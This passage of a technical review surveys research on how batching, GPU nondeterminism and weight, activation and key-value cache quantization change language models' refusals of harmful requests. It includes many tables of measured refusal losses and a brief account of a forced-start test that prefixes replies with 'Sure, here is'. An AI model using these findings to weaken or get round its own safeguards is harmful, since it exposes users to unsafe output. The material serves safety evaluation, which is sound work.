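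The overheads in the following table come from Gond and colleagues for the first two methods, Yuan and colleagues for the next two, and Cooper and colleagues for ReproFuse.

| Method | Same answer whatever the batch? | Same answer on another type of GPU? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | 24 to 36 percent less throughput in SGLang |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for selected requests | No | About 2 percent less throughput with one selected request in eleven |
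| Full FP32 | Nearly always | Nearly always | Twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Nearly always | Nearly always | 34 percent less memory than full FP32 |
| ReproFuse | Yes, for up to 64 requests at once | Nearly always | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

### Batch size and refusals

The most direct evidence on safety comes from four linked studies in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). The models were small, mostly with 1 to 3 billion weights. The studies used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause any of the differences. The safety prompts were harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and questions that test for social bias. Ordinary questions about knowledge, reasoning and common misconceptions served as a control, because a label change on a safety prompt means little if the model's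 other answers change just as often.

The first study compared three models' answers at batch sizes from 1 to 32, using 31,410 scored answers. The labels assigned to the answers changed on 0.51 percent of the safety prompts and 0.14 percent of the control questions. Taken at face value, this would mean that batch size changes safety behavior more than three times as often as it changes behavior on the control questions.

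Most of the difference came from the scoring. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real. The other 46 were mistakes by the automatic scorer, for example when a model refused both times but in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16 percent, close to the uncorrected rate for the control questions. At that rate, about one label would change in a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The correction depends on a single reviewer's judgments.

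In most runs, the test program sent requests at the same moment and left the engine to group them, so they may not always have shared a batch. To check, Kadadekar repeated part of the study, passing the prompts to the engine as one explicit batch. The outcome matched the earlier one in 99.4 percent of cases, so the way the requests arrived probably doesn't explain the low rate.

A second study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. It did not find the earlier excess on safety prompts, whose labels changed 0.94 times as often as those of control questions. The rate varied by model from zero to 2.39 percent. The type of safety training a model had received did not predict its rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The best predictor was how often the model's text changed, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation may be an artifact of the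 study's automatic scoring by text patterns, because more changes in wording create more chances for the scoring mistakes that the manual review had found.

In the larger study, batching changed 159 answers from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The net shift toward refusal is mildly reassuring.

The third study held the batch size at eight and tested whether the other requests in the batch matter, for instance whether a harmful request is processed with harmless requests or with other harmful ones. It found no overall effect. The test was weak because it could reliably detect only a shift of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first study, and because Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22 percent of cases.

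At a fixed batch size, the content of neighboring requests should not change a model's response to a given request, as long as the matrix shapes stay the same. Gond and colleagues point out that the numbers belonging to one request never enter the sums of another. Other requests matter only through the shapes of the matrices, which determine the order of addition.

The third study does not fit this neatly, since 28 of its 31 label changes with a clear direction went from refusal to compliance. Random changes would also lean that way if the models refused most of the harmful prompts to begin with. But in the larger study, more changes went from compliance to refusal, and 31 cases are too few to settle the question.

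In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by taking 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study and running them again on an H100 under vLLM. With the standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed, while with batch-invariant kernels neither the labels nor the text of the answers changed. Kadadekar chose the prompts for their instability, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The result does show that the order of addition was responsible for these changes, at least in one version of one serving engine with three small models.

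The effects could be larger in other setups. The models ran in FP16, whose rounding steps are one-eighth the size of those in BF16, and Yuan and colleagues usually saw more variation in BF16. None of the runs split a large model across several GPUs, as commercial services do.

The evidence that changing GPU type affects refusals is only indirect. When Cooper and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems, 67 percent of the problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types, while 17 percent of repeated runs on the same GPU differed. The two percentages count slightly different things, but they suggest that switching GPU type would change more refusals than an ordinary change of batch, though how many more is unknown. This applies to ordinary models, not to those deliberately built to behave differently on different chips.

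### An 8-bit method that amplifies the effect

The rest of the batch matters much more with LLM.int8(), a popular form of 8-bit quantization built into Transformers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face. LLM.int8() stores the weights in 8 bits and rounds most activations to 8-bit integers before each multiplication. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave three small models the 520 AdvBench prompts in batches of eight. They then shuffled the prompts, so that each one shared its batch with different prompts, and ran them again.

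For SmolLM2-1.7B at 16-bit precision, 92 percent of the replies were identical in the two orders and one refusal label changed. With 8-bit quantization using LLM.int8(), only 4 percent of the replies were identical and 35 labels (6.7 percent) changed. Gemma-3-1B had 7 label changes at 16 bits and 50 at 8 bits. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8 percent of the prompts, so its labels had almost no room to change, although 19 percent of its 8-bit replies differed in wording.

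The changes in SmolLM2-1.7B almost canceled out. Fifteen prompts got a refusal only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order. The model's refusal rate was higher at 8 bits than at 16 bits by 9.2 percentage points in the original order and by 10.0 in the shuffled order. An evaluator would have reached the same conclusion about the overall rate from either run, but might not have reached the same conclusion about why the model answered a particular prompt.

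These labels came from matching replies against a list of refusal phrases, which can mislabel them. Since 96 percent of the replies have new wording, some of the 35 changes are probably scoring errors of the kind Kadadekar found, and the true number may be lower.

Abbas and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which don't require a refusal scorer. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8 to 6.4 percent of the answers at 8 bits, compared with at most 0.6 percent at 16 bits. In two of the six models, rearranging the batch changed more answers than moving from 16 bits to 8 bits did. Repeating the same arrangement changed nothing, so the 8-bit method is deterministic but not batch-invariant.

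LLM.int8() keeps the few positions in the activation vectors that hold unusually large values at 16 bits. It selects them by looking at the whole batch, so one request could directly affect the arithmetic of another. This made the feature an obvious possible cause of the dependence on the batch, but the dependence remained in five of the six models when the group switched the feature off. It disappeared in all six when they kept the activations at 16 bits.

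Rounding activations is therefore enough to cause the effect. Suppose the permitted 8-bit values are 0.05 apart, and an activation is 0.12499 in one batch and 0.12501 in another. At 16-bit precision, this difference of 0.00002 is negligible. But rounding to the nearest permitted 8-bit value turns the first number into 0.10 and the second into 0.15, making the difference 2,500 times as large. This can happen at many positions in every layer.

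Using fewer bits doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to its batch. NF4, a common 4-bit format, compresses only the weights and computes with 16-bit activations. Rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4 percent of NF4 answers, about the same as without quantization. Adding empty padding to a prompt processed alone changed 2.2 to 5.6 percent of the 8-bit answers but at most 0.2 percent of the NF4 answers.

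### Batching compared with random sampling

Many services sample their answers instead of using greedy decoding. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often sampling affects refusals. Four models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label.

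| Model | Prompts with more than one label in five runs, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The seed has no effect at temperature 0, and both the inference stack and the judge contributed to the changes in the middle column. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies for only 18 percent of the prompts, so the stack was not deterministic. The judge ran at temperature 1 and gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's five replies matched exactly. If it were equally inconsistent on the remaining prompts, it would account for about 50 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such prompts, so its inconsistency on identical text explains very little of that model's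 5.1 percent.

Part of the gap between these results and Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16 percent comes from how the two researchers counted. Larsen compared five runs instead of two and used three possible labels, so there were more chances for a label to change. Another of Larsen's measures is easier to compare. With a different judge, the label of a single greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority label of five answers in 1.3 percent of cases. This is still eight times Kadadekar's figure, but Larsen's labels had no manual correction, and the set included many requests for which the label varied between runs. Of the 112 requests that involved copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

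At temperature 1, a single answer disagreed with the majority in 9.7 percent of cases, about seven times as often as at temperature 0. In a service that samples its answers, sampling therefore changes many more refusals than batching does at 16-bit precision. Deterministic inference doesn't reduce this variation. SGLang's deterministic mode lets a user attach a seed to a request, which makes a sampled answer repeatable, but with another seed the model may still comply with a request it refused under the first.

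## Does quantization make models refuse less?

Quantization to 8 bits has rarely changed a model's refusal rate by more than two or three percentage points. At 4 bits, the effect depends on the model and the quantization method. Many 4-bit versions refuse about as often as the original, a few refuse slightly more, and some lose most of their refusals while still producing fluent text. At 2 bits, drops in refusal are larger and more common, and many models also produce incoherent text. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

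### How quantization rounds weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It divides the weights into small groups, often of 128, and gives each group its own set of evenly spaced levels. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ levels, so the step between neighboring levels is

$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45 and each gets 4 bits. Sixteen levels have fifteen gaps between them, so the step is 0.75/15 = 0.05 and the levels are −0.30, −0.25, −0.20, ..., 0.45. The closest level to a weight of 0.12 is 0.10. The file stores only the number of that level, which is 8 (counting from zero), and the engine later computes −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. No weight in the group moves by more than half a step, or 0.025. With 8 bits the step would be about 0.003, and 0.12 would become 0.1206.

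One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight in its group. If the largest weight were 3.00 instead of 0.45, the sixteen levels would have to run from −0.30 to 3.00, in steps of 0.22. All the ordinary weights would then be rounded to just four levels: −0.30, −0.08, 0.14 and 0.36. Smaller groups limit how many weights are affected, but each group has to store its own range. Storing two 16-bit numbers for every 128 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

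### How the common formats differ

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel part of the error. It finds which errors matter most by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. AWQ uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply large activations, then scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision than the rest.

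GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. Its "k-quants" store different parts of a model at different precisions. A label such as Q4_K_M gives a nominal number of bits and the size of the mixture (M for medium), but the average number of bits per weight is usually higher. Ferrara measured a "4-bit" GGUF build of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build at 2.8. The 2-bit build mixed nine kinds of quantization and kept its output layer at about 4.5 bits.

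NF4 needs no calibration data. Its sixteen levels are fixed and unevenly spaced, closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats that recent chips can multiply directly. Both store each number as a sign and one of the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of numbers. In MXFP4 the block has 32 numbers and the scale must be a power of two. For the group in the example, the usual rule gives a scale of 0.0625. The weight 0.12 becomes 0.125, but 0.45 becomes 0.375, because 6 × 0.0625 is the largest value available. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale, so it can avoid cutting off the largest weight. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10 percent between the two formats, which two modifications to MXFP4 reduce to less than 1 percent.

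Two quantized builds with the same label can behave very differently. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) made two 4-bit GPTQ builds of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model answered 53.3 percent of medical exam questions correctly. The build calibrated on Wikipedia text scored 53.1 percent, but the one calibrated on medical exam questions scored 26.9 percent, barely better than guessing among four options.

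### Weights, activations and the cache

GPTQ, AWQ, GGUF k-quants and NF4 normally quantize only the weights. This saves memory, but the inference engine converts the weights back to higher precision before multiplying.

Quantizing the activations as well as the weights lets the chip multiply at low precision, which is faster. It is also riskier, because activations change with every prompt and a few positions in each vector tend to hold very large values, which have the same effect as the weight of 3.00 in the example. The model file doesn't determine whether the activations are quantized. Ferrara points out that, for identical files, one kernel can run the multiplications at 16 bits and another at 4 bits.

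The third target is the key-value cache. An operator can quantize it by changing an engine setting, which leaves the weights at 16 bits and requires no new model file. The model's name and file would therefore not show the change.

### Refusals can disappear while quality holds

Early studies gave mixed results. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026), *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Many of the early tests did not measure refusal. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability...* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) lists six earlier studies, three of which used only multiple-choice questions.

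In 2026, Kadadekar more directly tested the assumption that quantized models still refuse if they still write well. Teams that release quantized models often rely on this assumption, checking quality first and testing safety later, if at all. The test covered six models from four families, the largest in the 7-billion-weight class, and 45 quantized builds of them, for a total of 51 combinations of model and format. The quantized builds included GGUF builds at nominal precisions from 2 to 8 bits, along with five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits.

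Every build answered the same prompts with fixed decoding settings. Two of the three quality scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, compare an answer's wording with a reference answer, and the third measures coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of AdvBench requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal). Kadadekar then looked for builds whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points but that would still pass a quality check. In nine builds, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, and a tenth narrowly missed that limit.

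| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
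| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The table includes seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two others, made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would have caught them.

The GGUF builds did much better. According to the model that Kadadekar used as a judge, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in GGUF builds with a nominal precision of 4 bits or more. This doesn't show that GGUF's rounding method is safer, because a nominally 4-bit GGUF build usually has more bits per weight than an AWQ or GPTQ build, and the formats usually run on different engines.

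Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the larger losses. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9 percent of them, and all ten builds stayed in the table. Some of the smaller losses are less certain. By the first judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build moved by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would fall below the 10-point threshold.

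None of the quality scores Kadadekar tested would have reliably predicted the losses in every model. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two were positively related within some models and negatively related within others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, rose together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. No quality threshold can work for every model if the sign of the relationship changes from one to the next.

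### Probes of the model's internals

Measurements inside the network did not identify the dangerous builds either. The entropy at the first token and the refusal direction had failed to separate them from the rest, and Kadadekar's two other probes were hardly better. One tracked changes in the model's confidence, which had almost no relationship to the loss of refusals. The other examined the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error in these neurons was 1.39 times as large as in the others, which may help explain why refusals decline. But the excess also appeared in builds that had not lost refusals, so it couldn't be used to find the ones that had.

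The wording of the replies was more useful. Builds that lost refusals also tended to open their replies to harmful requests in more varied ways and to write longer refusal-like text. A score based on four such features flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the other 35. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs using these same builds, so the score may do worse on new ones. Computing the score also requires running harmful prompts through the build, so an evaluator might as well measure refusals directly.

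The probe in *Silent Alarm* estimates, at the last token of the prompt, which words the model is most ready to produce later, so it doesn't need generated answers. It then checks whether words about risk and refusal are more common for 313 forbidden requests than for harmless requests with alarming wording. Prosvirnin and colleagues applied it to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the effects differed between precisions. Such a probe could help explain why a build stopped refusing, since it distinguishes a model that no longer recognizes danger from one that recognizes it and answers anyway. But it can't replace a test of behavior, because a model can score well and still give a harmful answer.

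### Other audits of quantized weights

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1, which produced about 322,000 answers. A group of six judge models labeled the answers. The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

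With 4-bit AWQ, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest defenses, from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal suggest that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. Kadadekar's results are a reason for caution, because a model that lost 68 points of refusal must have originally refused at least 68 percent of the requests. A high original refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing after quantization.

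At temperature 1, up to 53 percent of decisions in the vulnerable models were unstable, even where average attack success had barely changed. Quantization and temperature did not systematically amplify each other's effects. An index of their combined effect, which is positive when the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Larsen likewise found that labels were least stable at temperature 1, although that setting also had the lowest overall compliance rate, 3.0 percent. Larsen suspects that this low rate partly reflects less coherent answers rather than safer behavior.

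Kharinaev and colleagues asked whether some quantization methods are consistently safer than others. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to 4 or 2 bits with four methods, and made a test of 1,067 difficult questions by filtering an older set. A judge model labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human experts 92 percent of the time. The table shows the share of answers it labeled safe.

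| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some important parts of the weights unquantized, was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe answers than the 4-bit QuIP# build, so using more bits did not always make a model safer. Twagirayezu and Mitra report that the same study tested 66 quantized variants of four models, presumably in an expanded edition, and likewise found that no method was consistently best.

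Five language experts also labeled the answers of some Llama builds by hand. With 2-bit QuIP#, the share of safe answers fell from 90.6 to 78.8 percent. Unsafe answers accounted for only about half of this drop, rising from 7.4 to 13.5 percent. Most of the rest was gibberish and repetition, which rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent.

Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 450 prompts that violate medical ethics. They used greedy decoding and identified refusals with a list of phrases. They saw no measurable loss with 8-bit GPTQ. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more. They suspect the increase was an error in detecting refusals with the phrase list.

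The paper reports relative changes, which can make small differences look large. Its largest loss, 28.3 percent, was in Meditron-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 10.2 to 7.3 percent. That is about 13 of 450 prompts, in a model that had no instruction training and rarely refused. Qwen2.5-7B had a net loss of 30 refusals. Twagirayezu and Mitra describe this as about one in six original refusals turning into compliance, but the true share could be higher because new refusals may have offset some of the lost ones.

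Quality was also a poor guide for Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions fell by less than 2 percent in relative terms, so it would have looked like one of the safer models to quantize.

### Quantizing the key-value cache

The most detailed study of cache quantization is *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, in which Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using greedy decoding and WildGuard as the judge model. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of the 520 AdvBench requests refused at each cache precision.

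| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 74.6% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 49.2% |
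| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.5% |

With an 8-bit cache, the refusal rate of each of the eleven models moved by no more than 0.6 points. With a 4-bit cache, ten of the eleven stayed within 3.5 points of the original, and Qwen2.5-7B collapsed. With a 2-bit cache, all eleven lost at least 45 points.

Most of the dramatic drops in refusals came with a large rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as silent, meaning that it does not show up in perplexity, but that description doesn't fit these cases. A perplexity of 6.5 is roughly like choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens at every step. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity went from 6.5 to about 45,000, so it had stopped working as a language model. WildGuard labeled only 10 percent of its replies to harmful requests as refusals, but 97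 percent of its replies to harmless ones, most likely because it was labeling gibberish. At 2 bits, perplexity rose to about ten times its original value in Mistral-Small-24B and by a much larger factor in the other ten models.

The study's best-known figure is that Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. This figure counts only changes from refusal to compliance. The original model refused 328 of the 520 requests, and the quantized version complied with 50 of those. But the quantized version still refused 322 requests in total, so it must have refused about 44 that the original had complied with. Overall, about 18 percent of the responses switched between refusal and compliance, while the refusal rate fell by about one percentage point.

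Yi-1.5-9B with a 3-bit cache is a more convincing case of silent loss. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 17 points, while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7 and it refused no more harmless requests than before.

A quantized model can refuse more harmful requests and still be worse at telling them apart from harmless ones. With a 3-bit cache instead of a 16-bit one, Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more harmful requests, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 7.6 to 30.4 percent.

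Very large values explain at least part of Qwen2.5-7B's drop in refusals. When Xu and colleagues quantized only the first layer's cache to 3 bits, the model lost 69 percent of its refusals in a small test. They also tried KIVI, which gives each position in the key vectors its own range, so that one large value no longer makes the quantization of neighboring values coarser. At 4 bits, the model refused 85.8 percent of the AdvBench requests with KIVI, compared with 10.0 percent without it.

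Most of these results come from a simulation that rounds the cached numbers and converts them straight back to 16 bits, so the group also ran Qwen2.5-7B on the vLLM engine with a real 8-bit floating-point (FP8) cache and 100 AdvBench requests. The refusal rate fell from 99 to 93 percent with the FP8 version that has three mantissa bits, and to 69 percent with the version that has two. Evenly spaced 8-bit levels had caused almost no loss in the simulation, so knowing that a cache is 8-bit isn't enough to tell how precise it is. The FP8 test covered only one model, the one most sensitive to cache errors.

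*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* calls cache quantization a production default, but in its own vLLM test the engine's automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits, so the operator had to choose FP8.

### Where refusals hold

The evidence is fairly consistent that quantizing weights to 8 bits has little effect on refusal. Refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's Q8_0 builds, and Twagirayezu and Mitra saw no measurable loss. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports a 30-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B, but that came from an FP8 cache, not from 8-bit weights.

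*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) suggests why 8-bit errors matter so little. It compared quantized builds of two models that choose among fixed answers, and recorded the probability that the original model had given its answer in each decision that changed. In the smaller model, Q8_0 changed no decision in which that probability was above 0.66. The limit was 0.87 for FP8, 0.94 for the 4-bit Q4_K_M and 0.97 for NVFP4. If refusals behave the same way, 8-bit quantization would affect only borderline refusals, while 4-bit formats would occasionally reverse a confident one.

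Ferrara's study, QuantiBias, is the clearest case of refusals persisting under severe compression. The Qwen model's refusal rate stayed at about 98 percent down to 1.1 bits per weight, and its refusal rate for harmless but alarming requests stayed near 33 percent. However, Ferrara describes the 1.1-bit build as a separate model built for very low precision, so the study tests ordinary quantization only down to 2.8 bits.

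The same model often produced stereotypes when Ferrara asked it open-ended questions. Whether the rate increased with quantization depends on which model judged the answers. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rate rose from 4.2 percent in the 4-bit build to 7.8 percent in the 1.1-bit build. With Claude Sonnet 5, it was much higher throughout but nearly flat, at 23.8 and 26.6 percent. Ferrara therefore calls the increase provisional. Results from a second set of questions give it more support. The rate rose between the 4-bit and 2.8-bit builds with both judges, and with Claude Sonnet 5, the stricter of the two, it went from 13.5 to 23.0 percent.

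Other studies of bias also disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), the average rate of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 percent at 16 bits to 24.2 percent at 3 bits. Quantization reduced stereotyped answers to questions that had always received them, but the average rose because far more of the original answers were unbiased and could become stereotyped. Noise can lower a high refusal rate in the same way, because most of the answers it can change are refusals.

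*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantized models generated more stereotypes in text but showed a weaker preference for stereotyped sentences in their probabilities. The study attributes the second result to a general loss of confidence. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), 26 of 50 quantized builds gave fewer biased answers than the originals. Twenty of those 26 also declined more questions they should have answered, so part of the improvement came from answering less.

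### Large models and FP8 or FP4 serving

There is very little evidence on large models. The largest model in the independent refusal audits above has 72 billion weights, and Xu and colleagues quantized only its cache. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) converts the weights and activations of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights to NVFP4, but it calibrates on science, common-sense and mathematics text and measures only benchmark accuracy. Those scores don't show whether the model refuses less, since quality predicted refusals poorly in the smaller models.

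Direct measurements of refusal under FP8 and FP4 serving are just as scarce. The best comes from a developer's test of its own model, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in BF16, 89.7 percent in FP8 and 88.5 percent in NVFP4. It answered 81.5, 81.6 and 82.1 percent of harmless requests in the same three formats. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the report attributes similar ones in its capability benchmarks to random sampling. Because the figures are overall rates, they measure the net change but not how many requests were refused in one format and answered in another.

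The table below shows the measured changes in percentage points relative to the 16-bit original or the highest precision available. A minus sign means fewer refusals or safe answers unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Models | Formats | Size and sign of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7B | GGUF, 2 to 8 bits | At most 2.7 either way at 4 bits and above; −11 to −14 in three builds at 2 or 3 bits whose quality held or nearly held |
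| Kadadekar | Same six | AWQ and GPTQ, 4 bits | −12 to −68 in seven of eleven builds whose quality held |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | GPTQ, 8 bits; AWQ, 4 bits | At 4 bits, attack success unchanged or lower in seven models; 17.5 higher in SmolLM3-3B |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Four methods, 4 and 2 bits | Safe answers +0.2 to −8.6 at 4 bits, −4.0 to −14.7 at 2 bits |
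| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Five, 7B to 8B | GPTQ, 8 and 4 bits | No measurable loss at 8 bits; −6.6 in Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, slight rise in Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | Eleven, 3.8B to 72B | Integer cache, 8 to 2 bits | At most 0.6 either way at 8 bits; −89 in Qwen2.5-7B and −3.4 to +1.3 in the others at 4 bits; −45 to −97 at 2 bits |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | Qwen2.5-7B | FP8 cache in vLLM | −6 or −30, depending on the FP8 version |
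| Ferrara | Qwen 27B | Mostly GGUF, 5.2 to 1.1 bits | No change in refusals; possible rise in stereotypes |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam | FP8 and NVFP4 | +0.8 in FP8, −0.4 in NVFP4 |

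## Why do quantization studies disagree, and can refusals be preserved?

Audits of quantized models disagree partly because each build has its own rounding error, and two errors of the same size can shift a model's behavior in opposite directions. Judges add to the disagreement when their mistakes change with the precision of the model they are labeling. These two causes explain many of the small, conflicting effects in the literature, but not why a few builds lost most of their refusals. Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve refusals, but so far they have tested most of them on only one quantization method each.

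### Size or pattern?

Quantization replaces a model's original weights $W$ with $W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. If every error of the same size as $E$ would change refusals in the same way, the effect depends only on the model, and audits of that model should agree whichever quantization method was used. If the pattern of $E$ matters, one 4-bit build could refuse more often than the original model while another refuses less often.

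Kaya tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two ways. The forced-start test used 562 harmful requests and began each reply with eight preset tokens of compliance. The free-start test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin the reply itself. The main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights.

The 8-bit builds provided a baseline for how many labels change when quantization has no important effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit quantization changed 54 of the 562 forced-start labels, 29 toward harmful output and 25 away. The 4-bit build changed 101 labels, 68 toward harmful output and 33 away, which is too lopsided to be chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit quantization changed 104 labels, but 52 went each way.

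Random sampling gives another baseline. Kaya found that two sampled runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9 percent of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4 percent.

The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed the share of answers that did what the prompt asked, in percentage points. Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant.

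| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |

Llama complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8 percent after it. That doesn't make the quantized build safer. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent instead of 9.5, so it seems to have become warier of the style and not better at recognizing harm. (This comparison was exploratory.)

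The shift also depended on Llama generating the opening of its reply. When Kaya made the replies to the same jailbreak prompts begin with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit build complied 1.3 points less often than the original, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The Qwen3-4B results show how small samples can mislead. On the 200 prompts that Kaya used to develop the free-start test, the model's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often, and the result looked highly significant. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

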